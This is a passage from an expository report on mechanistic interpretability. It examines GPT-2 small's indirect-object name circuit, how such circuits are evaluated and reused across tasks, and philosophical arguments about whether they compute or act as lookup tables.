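The normalisation factor, by contrast, depends on the length of the residual stream, so two outputs that changed the length equally would change the factor equally, whichever names they encoded. Repair through normalisation is a causal effect of an earlier state, but it does not depend on what that state represents.

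The links among the late heads are hard to separate. Once 10.7 has suppressed a prediction, 11.10 has less left to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, only 11.10 had a clearly curved response. When they set the output of 10.7 along with those of the name-movers, instead of letting it respond, the curve became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. Much of the name-movers' apparent effect on 11.10 had reached it through 10.7.

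## How much the name circuit explains, and where else it appears

The evidence for the name circuit has so far come from tests of single heads, single links or small groups. These tests don't show how much of GPT-2 small's behavior the 26 heads explain together, or whether their links matter outside the sentences where researchers found them.

### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues judged the whole circuit by three criteria, all based on the average logit difference, $F$. $F(M)$ is its value for the full model, and $F(C)$ is its value for a circuit $C$ when every head outside $C$ gives its average output on ABC sentences, in which no name repeats.

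The first criterion is faithfulness, which asks whether the circuit does the task about as well as the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, a gap of 0.46. It uses only 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and token position.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of heads, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one chain has a perfectly faithful circuit. The omission shows up only when the researcher removes that chain from both the circuit and the model, because the circuit then fails and the model doesn't. The second criterion, completeness, generalises this test. For every set of heads $K$ inside the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

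$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where $\setminus K$ means "with the heads in $K$ removed". The circuit has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. The scores were small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. They then searched for bad cases, building up each set one head at a time and choosing the head that widened the gap most from a random sample of ten. This search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, about as large as the logit difference of the whole circuit. One of the sets contained two name-movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not interpret these mixed sets. A search for the worst case will exaggerate the typical error, but a gap this large means that the 26 heads are not a complete account of how the model does the task.

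The third criterion, minimality, asks whether every head belongs in the circuit. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is needed because a backup head makes little difference until other heads are removed. Every head passed, but the scores varied widely. Duplicate-token head 0.1 changed the logit difference by 1.30, while backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 changed it by only 0.04, about 1% of the model's total.

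Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three heads with more diffuse attention. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, probably because its errors cancel. Leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference, and leaving out helpful heads lowers it. The smaller circuit matched the full model less closely when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the search for bad cases found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

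### What the MLPs contribute

All of these tests left the model's 12 MLPs in place, so the 87% figure applies to the 26 heads and the MLPs together. Removing any one of the 11 MLPs after the first has little effect on task performance, but removing all 11 makes the wrong name about three times as probable as the right one.

Only attention heads can carry information from earlier words to the end of the sentence, including the fact that "John" appears twice. But an MLP can change that information at any position along the way, and path patching counts a route as direct even if it passes through an MLP. Some of the circuit's links may therefore include a step that nobody has described.

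We can't infer how large that step is from the model's failure without those eleven MLPs, because removing them all at once changes the input to nearly every later head. The model might then do badly on almost any task.

### Sentences that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict where the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make it more likely to answer wrongly. They added a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the clause in which John gives something away. As a control, they used the subject's name in the added sentence instead.

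| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Subject mentioned once more | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Indirect object mentioned once more | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra length as the cause. This is a successful prediction about new sentences, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

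The model still prefers the right name in about three quarters of these sentences. The circuit's simple rule of dropping every repeated name can't explain this, because it leaves no name to output. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) therefore ran the circuit itself on such sentences, with 200 prompts of each kind.

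| Mentions of the indirect object | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit does better than the full model on sentences that the circuit's rule can't solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", so the test replaces their outputs at the second "Mary" with averages. The inhibition heads then receive a signal that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, and the circuit gets the right answer. In the full model, inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

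The same restriction does no harm on the original sentences, because they repeat only the subject's name. A high faithfulness score on those sentences could not have revealed the problem.

Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences and found all the original heads again. The new circuits shared 92% of their connections with the original for two mentions and 85% for three, and the additions came from the extra words. So the heads keep working on sentences that researchers did not use to find them, which is good evidence on our third question. The three-step rule doesn't generalise as well. It describes what the heads achieve when one name is repeated, but it is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names.

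On sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of about 77%, and Nainani and colleagues report about 89%. Both measure only which of the two names the model prefers, so the difference probably comes from the wording. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports 68.4% without saying what counts as correct. This is probably a preference figure too, because the paper reports about 99% on ordinary sentences, which matches the usual preference figure and is well above the roughly 80% reported elsewhere for GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task.

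### Changing the ablation, and the model's mistakes

Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the heads outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders made this point in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Zhang, Geng and colleagues give figures for the 26-head circuit in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). On their scale, 0 is the result with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's result, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 87%.

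They also checked whether the circuit favors the same name as the model, including when the model is wrong. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 884 of 100,000 sentences.

| What replaces the other heads' outputs | Faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over ABC sentences | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
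| Outputs on one ABC sentence | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to keep the predictions close to the model's | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

The same heads get a faithfulness score of 0.956 or 0.644 depending on the method, so the score means little unless the method is reported with it. The lower score may be partly due to interference, because outputs from a single ABC sentence carry information about other names.

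The last column shows a more serious problem. Only two answers are possible here, so whenever the circuit fails to reproduce a mistake, it gives the right name. With averages as replacements, this happens on about 85% of the sentences that the model gets wrong. The average logit difference doesn't reveal this because mistakes are so rare. Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit agreed with the model less often on mistakes than on correct answers that were equally close. So the disagreement isn't just due to the mistakes being close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse.

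To find the missing parts, they searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position, and chose 63 that helped the circuit reproduce the model's mistakes. On 26,000 new sentences, where the model made 225 mistakes, these additions raised the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure raised the share to between 17% and 41%, and simply biasing the circuit towards the subject's name raised it to 20%.

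Many of the mistakes came through a link that the original circuit already contained. Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 mistakes that only the extended circuit reproduced. They inserted the changed part of the inhibition heads' output into the name-movers' queries in the original circuit, leaving the name-movers' keys and values unchanged. The original circuit then chose the wrong name in 120 of the 137 sentences. The link from the inhibition heads to the name-movers therefore carries misleading information as well as correct information, and the name-movers act on either. This is further evidence on our second question, whether the content of the earlier state determines what the later one does.

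Unexpectedly, some of that content came from the object word, which the added heads read in sentences ending with phrases such as "gave a bone to". When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from that word with information from "snack", 107 of the 137 answers became correct. When they also held the inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. An account based only on the repeated name's position and identity leaves out the object. The object word might only weaken or strengthen those two signals, though, and the researchers did not identify which feature of the word matters.

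A second cause of mistakes involves the name-movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had not studied. Five first-layer heads at the indirect object's position, and later MLPs, change the keys there. Inserting the changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes. Both causes can occur in the same sentence. The extended circuit still fails to reproduce 56 of the 225 mistakes.

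### One task, several circuits

All these scores are averages over many sentences, which can hide differences between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence. They began with the heads that directly raise the right name's logit. For each word these heads attend to, they looked for a small set of earlier outputs, each along one direction, whose removal would lower the attention below a threshold. They then repeated this search on the heads that wrote those outputs.

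In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the subject or the indirect object came first. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more groups, which matched differences in the wording of the sentence. Many of the signals in GPT-2 small were similar across the two name orders, but the signals that name-mover head 9.9 received in one order pointed partly in the opposite direction from those it received in the other.

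If one direction controls whether head 9.9 avoids the first or the second name, as *Talking Heads* found, changing the order of the names should reverse the signal even if the mechanism is the same, with the same link carrying different content. But the traces also differ in how they pick out the right name. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that an automatic procedure labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. When the indirect object comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. This fits the finding by Kissane and colleagues that the word "and" between the names matters. The labels are weaker evidence than the traces, because a language model wrote them and Franco and colleagues used a language model to judge them.

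Rai and colleagues tested how far circuits carry over between versions of the task. They used an automated method that estimates the importance of each connection and keeps the top 5%, so these are not the circuit of Wang and colleagues. They found a circuit on each version and tested it on the others. Some results for GPT-2 small, again on a scale from 0 to 1, are:

| Circuit found on | Tested on | Score | Score of the circuit found on the test version |
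|---|---|---|---|
| Subject first | Indirect object first | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Indirect object first | Subject first | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Names | "Person X" and "Person Y" | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| "Person X" and "Person Y" | Names | 0.60 | 0.73 |

They compared seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small and counted a transfer as a failure if the loss exceeded the variation from resampling the test sentences. Six pairs transferred in only one direction, and one, names and letters, transferred in neither. Names and letters also failed in both directions in two larger models. Failure in only one direction is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than failure in both, because one circuit may contain the other.

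The circuits for names and letters shared 30% of their combined connections. The baseline for comparison is 58%, the overlap between two circuits found on separate halves of the same version, so the method gives noticeably different circuits even when the kind of sentence stays the same. Franco and colleagues cite *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), which reports that circuits found by this kind of method can vary a great deal in structure. Rai and colleagues cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

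A single faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed name sentences with repeated lists of names, which a model can continue by induction, and searched for one circuit on the combined dataset.

| Circuit found on | Score on the name task | Score on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|
| Name task | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Repeated lists | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.63 | 0.63 |

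Of the mixed circuit's connections, 39% appeared only in the name circuit, 32% only in the list circuit and 27% in both, although nothing in the bottom row suggests two mechanisms. GPT-2 small's induction heads take part in both tasks, but much of the circuit around them differs.

If several circuits reproduce a behavior, we can't tell from a good score which one the model uses. This weakens any claim based on the score of a whole circuit. It matters less for individual links, such as the one from the inhibition heads to the name-movers' queries, because Wang and colleagues tested those by changing them with the rest of the model in place.

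### The same heads with other languages and tasks

Franco and colleagues extended the name task to English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The model used many of the same components in all four languages. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so the languages shared some signals but not others, even when they used the same heads. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others. Across the six pairs of languages, the distance between circuits correlated with differences in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88), though six pairs are too few to put much weight on these numbers.

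Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and found the same main groups of heads. The model preferred the right name in all 1,000 of their sentences. One difference was a negative head, 19.1, which helps the model by attending to the second mention of the subject and lowering that name's logit, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small work against the right answer.

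They then tried a different task. Each prompt gives a worked example, then lists three other objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colors, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The 49.6% is how often the model's top prediction was correct, so it isn't comparable with a measure of preference between two names.

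The steps resemble those of the name task:

| Step | Name task | Color task |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads find the repeated name | Largely the same heads find the object in the question |
| Directing the mover heads through their queries | Inhibition heads indicate which name to avoid | "Content gatherer" heads indicate which object the question is about |
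| Copying the answer | Mover heads copy the remaining name | Mostly the same mover heads copy a color |

Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads for each task, 32 heads altogether. The two tasks shared 25 of them, or 78%. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and the negative head were in the top 2% only for names, and three content gatherers only for colors. By contrast, they found almost no overlap between GPT-2 small's name circuit and its circuit for completing a span of years, which another group had described.

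The researchers tested the three content gatherers by stopping them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing, but stayed at about 50% when they did the same to three random heads from the same layers. The color task therefore depends on the same kind of link as the name task, in which earlier heads write something at the end of the prompt that determines where the mover heads look. The repeated-word heads feed the values of the content gatherers, just as they feed the values of the inhibition heads in the name task.

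The inhibition heads are also active on the color task, but they don't help. They attend to all the listed colors instead of only the wrong ones, and replacing their contribution to the mover heads' queries improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. Someone who looked only at which heads were active could easily have counted them as part of the mechanism.

Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make this part of the model behave as it does on the name task. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. The model doesn't use this link well on the color task by itself, since the experimenters had to correct the signal. But the mover heads responded to the corrected signal even though the words were colors instead of names. This is strong evidence that the link does not depend on the sentences in which researchers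 first found it.

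## Do these circuits separate computation from table lookup?

The argument that these circuits separate computation from table lookup is based on how many inputs they handle and what happens when an experimenter changes a state halfway through the computation.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a table with an answer for every possible 20-token input would need about 10<sup>94</sup> rows. Even a table restricted to ten random tokens followed by the same ten would need about 10<sup>47</sup>. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and its training text could have contained almost none of these repeated sequences. Its induction heads continue them anyway, so the model can't be retrieving a stored answer for each whole input.

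That rules out one kind of table but shows little about what the model does instead. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, retell a thought experiment by Kenneth Li that shows what the second part adds. You play the board game Othello near a window, calling out each move, and a crow outside starts calling out moves that are nearly always legal. It may just be repeating familiar sequences of sounds. Then you find seeds on its perch, laid out like the pieces on your board. You rearrange a few while the crow is away, and when it returns it calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Researchers got the same kind of result from a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves, by changing its internal record of the board.

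The two circuits support the two parts of the argument unequally. Induction heads work on arbitrary tokens, but there is mostly indirect evidence that the content of the previous-token head's label steers them. The evidence about content is much better for the inhibition heads, since replacing their signal reverses the model's preference between the names, but most of it comes from one family of sentences. The full argument therefore draws on both circuits, which is reasonable in GPT-2 small because two induction heads take part in both tasks.

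### What philosophers have concluded

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) treats the induction circuit as an example of what the philosopher Nicholas Shea calls non-content-specific computation, which applies the same procedure whatever the inputs represent. Long addition works this way, unlike recalling that Paris is in France, which does not help with any other city. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head writes a label for the previous token into the same subspace of the residual stream, whatever that token is.

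Millière and Buckner compare this subspace to a variable in a computer program. A programmer can write an instruction to use whatever value is stored at a certain location without knowing what that value will be. The induction head likewise reads whichever token the earlier head has stored. They call the two cases "somewhat analogous", and the qualification is needed because a subspace can look like a variable but work for only a few values. Bietti and colleagues trained a model whose induction head responded only to the few characters that had served as triggers in training.

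Millière and Buckner draw their explicit conclusion about lookup tables from a different case, small transformers that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo P. In this arithmetic, the count returns to 0 after P − 1, like the hours on a clock. The models first memorized the sums they saw and failed on others. They then learned to represent each number as a rotation and add the rotations, which works for any pair. If P is 7, one step is a turn of about 51.4°. The sum 5 + 4 is a turn of 462.9°, which is one full circle and 102.9° more, or two steps, so the answer is 2. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply once training had removed the memorized answers. Millière and Buckner conclude that the early phase fits the view that the models are giant lookup tables, and that the later phases are evidence against it.

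The argument from size cannot rule out a lookup table for addition modulo P, because a complete table has only P² entries, few enough for a network to store. Such a table and the rotation method would give the same answer for every sum, so it took internal evidence to distinguish them.

Beckmann and Queloz build a broader account around such findings. They distinguish three kinds of understanding that a language model might have:

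- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as the many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, and can keep track of changes such as moves on a board.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorized facts with a circuit that connects them.

The induction circuit seems to fit the last description, because one procedure covers repetitions of any token. The fit is looser than for modular addition, where the general method displaced the memorized answers. A language model keeps both the general procedure and its memorized statistics about which word follows which, and those statistics can outweigh an induction head's output. Beckmann and Queloz do not claim that any of this amounts to human understanding, which they think is radically different. They would rather ask what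 kinds of understanding models have than whether models understand.

### A table consulted in stages

Block's tree-searching machine also has states that cause later states, and a critic could say that the induction circuit, like that machine, still looks up its answers, but in three steps. The first table maps the token A to a label for A, the second lists which labels match which tokens, and the third maps a copied token to a higher logit.

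The reply depends on what each state contains. Every node in Block's tree belongs to one history of one conversation. If an experimenter moved the machine to a node from another conversation, it would continue that conversation, because the active node is its only record of what came before. Wang and colleagues made a comparable transfer in one of their six substitutions, from "When Tom and Alice went …, Tom gave" into our sentence about Mary and John. A lookup tree that jumped to the other sentence's node would answer "Alice", and its preference between "Mary" and "John" would have no reason to change. The model's preference did change, from "Mary" to "John". The inserted state specified a position in the sentence, and the model used the name at that position in the current sentence.

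The criterion should therefore also require reusable content, meaning that a state can combine with states it has never accompanied before. The three-step description of the induction circuit meets this condition because the same label for A works in every text that contains A, whatever follows it. If a critic still calls a circuit with reusable states a lookup table, that is no longer an objection to saying that it computes, because a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, also uses a finite table of rules at every step.

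The difference between lookup and computation is a matter of degree. A system might have reusable states for names and still need a separate entry for each sentence pattern. GPT-2 small may be partly like this, given that its name circuit uses somewhat different signals depending on which name comes first.

### One term in a sum

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson write about earlier thoughts causing later ones, which suggests that we can tell the thoughts apart. A head's output is harder to pick out because the model adds it to the residual stream, and later heads receive only the total.

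The outputs can also overlap. According to Beckmann and Queloz, models probably store more features in a layer than it has dimensions, by using directions that are nearly but not quite at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, causes some interference. Suppose one head writes 3 units along a direction $u$ and another component writes 2 units along a direction at 88° to it. A later head that reads along $u$ receives

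$$3 + 2\cos 88^\circ \approx 3.07$$

so the second output changes the reading by about 2%. A sum can thus carry several quantities that later heads read almost independently.

The objection does show that the head may be the wrong unit. All four inhibition heads contribute to the position signal. If one wrote less along the relevant direction and another wrote correspondingly more, the name-mover heads would receive the same query. It is therefore more accurate to say that the position signal affects where the name-mover heads attend than that head 8.6 acts on head 9.9.

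Millière and Buckner take three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The state must carry information about a feature, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the feature. The position signal meets all three. It varies with where the repeated name first stood, the name-movers depend on it, and it causes them to make errors when it comes from another sentence. Many of the mistakes the model makes without an experimenter's intervention also pass through the same heads, which is further evidence for the third condition.

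However, researchers have more freedom when they identify states by quantities rather than by heads, because they can define endless quantities from any activation. Makelov and colleagues showed that a badly chosen quantity can seem to control an answer even when the model does not normally use it.

### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction sets out what a good choice must achieve. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the theory to explain when a physical system implements an algorithm. Its central idea is that changes to the system must correspond to changes in the algorithm.

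Let $L$ be the system and $H$ the algorithm, treated as a set of variables that depend on one another. A map $\tau$ translates states of the system into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on one into interventions on the other. For every permitted intervention $i$, we need

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

The left side changes the system, lets it run and translates the result. The right side makes the corresponding change in the algorithm and runs it. If the two sides always agree, the algorithm correctly predicts what the system would do under every such change.

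A simple algorithm for the name task has variables for the first name and the second name, and a variable $R$ that is 1 if the first name recurs and 2 if the second does. It outputs the name in the other position. For our example $R$ is 2, so the output is "Mary", and setting $R$ to 1 changes the output to "John". The matching intervention on GPT-2 small replaces the inhibition heads' outputs with outputs that carry the opposite position signal. The algorithm correctly predicts which name the model preferred on average in all six substitutions that Wang and colleagues made. It doesn't predict that a conflicting token signal weakens the preference, so it is only an approximate description of the network.

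Geiger and colleagues allow the translation to have two steps. First, a one-to-one mapping may recode the system's state, for example by rotating the axes along which we measure activations. The translation then sorts the recoded numbers into groups, each standing for one variable of the algorithm or for none. To show why recoding is needed, they use a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. An algorithm for this would check each pair and then compare the results. Researchers could not find those two intermediate results in any groups of neurons, but they found both after a rotation.

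Geiger and colleagues argue that a system implements an algorithm only if some translation of this kind exists, a principle they call "No Computation without Abstraction".

### Mappings that fit anything

If the recoding can be any one-to-one mapping, even a lookup table can pass the test. For example, a machine that handles four sentences could find the row that matches its input, copy the row number into a register and print the answer stored in that row.

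| Row | Names in order | Giver | Stored answer | Row number recoded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary, John | John | Mary | Mary first, $R$ = 2 |
| 2 | Mary, John | Mary | John | Mary first, $R$ = 1 |
| 3 | John, Mary | Mary | John | John first, $R$ = 2 |
| 4 | John, Mary | John | Mary | John first, $R$ = 1 |

Suppose we run the machine on the first sentence and replace $R$ with its value from the fourth. The recoded state becomes "Mary first, $R$ = 1", which is row 2, so the machine prints "John". The algorithm gives the same answer after this swap, and the two also agree after every other swap. But no part of this machine detects a repeated name. We supplied the information about which rows differ only in the giver when we recoded the states.

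Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. Their theorem makes five assumptions about a network and a task:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activation in that layer would lead to that answer.
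4. The layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network already solves the task.

If these conditions hold and the recoding is unrestricted, the network counts as implementing every algorithm for the task when tested with interventions that use values from other inputs.

The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested those experimentally. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or second name recurs. They trained a recoding of each model's middle layer so that swapping this variable between sentences would make the model give the algorithm's answer, then measured how often it did so on test sentences.

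When the recoding was a small neural network, the score was essentially perfect for models of every size with random weights, even though such models can't do the task. Their activations still differ from one sentence to the next, so a flexible enough recoding can learn which activation to substitute to get each answer. The two smallest models hadn't learned the task even after full training, yet a recoding could align them with the algorithm fairly well.

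Restricting the recoding to linear maps gave more sensible results. The 410-million-parameter model became able to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear score roughly tracked this ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, while a large non-linear recoding scored nearly 100% throughout training. But the linear recoding sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too may have learned part of the task.

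These results come from Pythia, not GPT-2 small, and concern one variable spread over a whole layer instead of particular heads. They are a serious problem for any claim that rests only on a trained recoding, but they have little bearing on the six substitutions, which used no trained recoding that could have supplied the answer.

### Which mappings to allow

Geiger and colleagues aren't troubled by the theorem. They point out that it gives a method for controlling a network through variables that people understand, which is much of what we want from a causal explanation. They are even inclined to accept that a system implements an algorithm whenever a mapping between the two exists. By that standard, our four-row machine implements the name algorithm.

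They are also somewhat reassured that Sutter and colleagues found it hard to identify suitable mappings in practice. That difficulty arose with one algorithm for the task with two pairs, where the score stayed near chance for every type of mapping, but not with the name task.

Geiger and colleagues' better answer is that an explanation should also help predict what a system will do with untried inputs. To do this, the mapping has to use states that are natural to the system. Linear mappings are a plausible choice for language models, and Geiger and colleagues say they know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable with a non-linear form. But they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, so the restriction to linear mappings may not suit every system. They also cite work in which variables located by linear mappings helped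 predict a model's behavior on changed versions of a task.

Sutter and colleagues give good evidence for using generalization as the test. When they trained a recoding on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. Our four-row machine fails in the same way. If we add a row for Alice and Tom, the recoding doesn't cover the new row, and we have to extend it by hand. Requiring a mapping to work on new inputs therefore comes close to requiring reusable content, the condition that separated the name circuit from Block's tree.

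Sutter and colleagues consider other options, such as weighing a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. They note that researchers had a similar argument about probes and never settled how complex a probe should be. Nobody has a principled threshold for the complexity of mappings either, so the strength of a claim that a network implements an algorithm will depend on how much of the computation the mapping itself performs.

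### Unrolling the circuit

GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens of input, so a table with roughly 10<sup>4,814</sup> rows could reproduce its output on every possible input. The difference between a circuit and a table that behave identically might seem to be only in how we describe them.

Block used the same kind of reasoning about people. He argued that an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many different stimuli, like a camera with a fixed grid of black and white dots. In a limited time, it could receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli, so programmers could in principle list them all with suitable responses. Block thought the process matters as well as the behavior, so he did not conclude that the being was a lookup table.

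Changing one row of the unrolled table changes one answer, whereas changing what the previous-token head writes for A can change the prediction in any text where A recurs. The table also contains no label that an experimenter could swap, although a permissive enough recoding could create one, as it did for the four-row machine.

Unrolling is a good objection to the claim that behavior alone shows that a system is computing, but it does not count against claims based on interventions.

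### Whether matching and copying are too simple

A text editor's search function also finds an earlier match, and nobody thinks it understands the document. Block attributed his machine's lack of intelligence to its elementary processing, and the processing in a head that compares two vectors and copies a third is also simple.

One reply is that every complex process has simple parts. Block discusses a similar point by William Lycan, who asked readers to imagine shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's brain. You might find it absurd that the molecules bouncing around you had anything to do with an experience. Block accepted that focusing on the parts can distort our intuitions about the whole. So we can infer little from the simplicity of an induction head about a model that contains many such heads along with much else.

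The reply answers a quick dismissal of language models, but it doesn't show that these circuits think. Block also described machines that don't use lookup but that he still considered arguably unintelligent. One calculates the paths of all the particles in your body and moves a robot accordingly. Another uses a description of your psychological mechanisms to deduce what you would say. Both work out their answers through intermediate states. Block objected that the causal relations among such a machine's states do not mirror those among our mental states.

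The circuits in this report offer no evidence of such a match. Induction heads and name-mover heads show that a transformer can store a piece of information, find it later and act on its content. This ability is one necessary condition for thought, but Block's examples suggest that many unintelligent systems could meet it too.

### What behavior can settle

Some critics think Block's machine fails on its behavior alone. Its table covers conversations of a fixed length, and a tester could keep talking past that length. Block answered that people also stop, because they die. The critic can reply that people could in principle continue indefinitely if we ignore death, boredom and limits on memory. Block granted that this may be true under some idealization, but he thought that stating the idealization would require mentioning mental mechanisms, which a behaviorist is trying to avoid.

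Daniel Dennett preferred to amend the behavioral definition to require that an intelligent system give sensible responses without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block replied that this is already a condition on internal processing. He added that if the system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid such growth altogether, people might not qualify.

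The critics are right that, for real language models, the argument from random sequences needs no intervention. It relies on the model's output and the fact that no physical device could store a big enough table. This argument is enough for anyone who wants to know only whether GPT-2 is literally Block's machine.

A partial lookup table is a more realistic worry than a complete one. Millière and Buckner report evidence that GPT-4's training data included solutions to problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, and that the model did much worse on problems that were not in the data. Its score on the familiar problems could come from stored answers, a general method or both. Testing on new problems helps to separate these possibilities, but it does not show which method the system uses, and it can mislead if the new problems resemble old ones.

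Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that interpretability has to be grounded in behavior, and several results in this report support that view. The name circuit looked accurate until researchers compared its answers with the model's on sentences that repeat both names and on sentences the model gets wrong. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the internal evidence for the algorithm was essentially perfect even in models with random weights, and researchers could tell that the evidence was misleading only because those models failed at the task.
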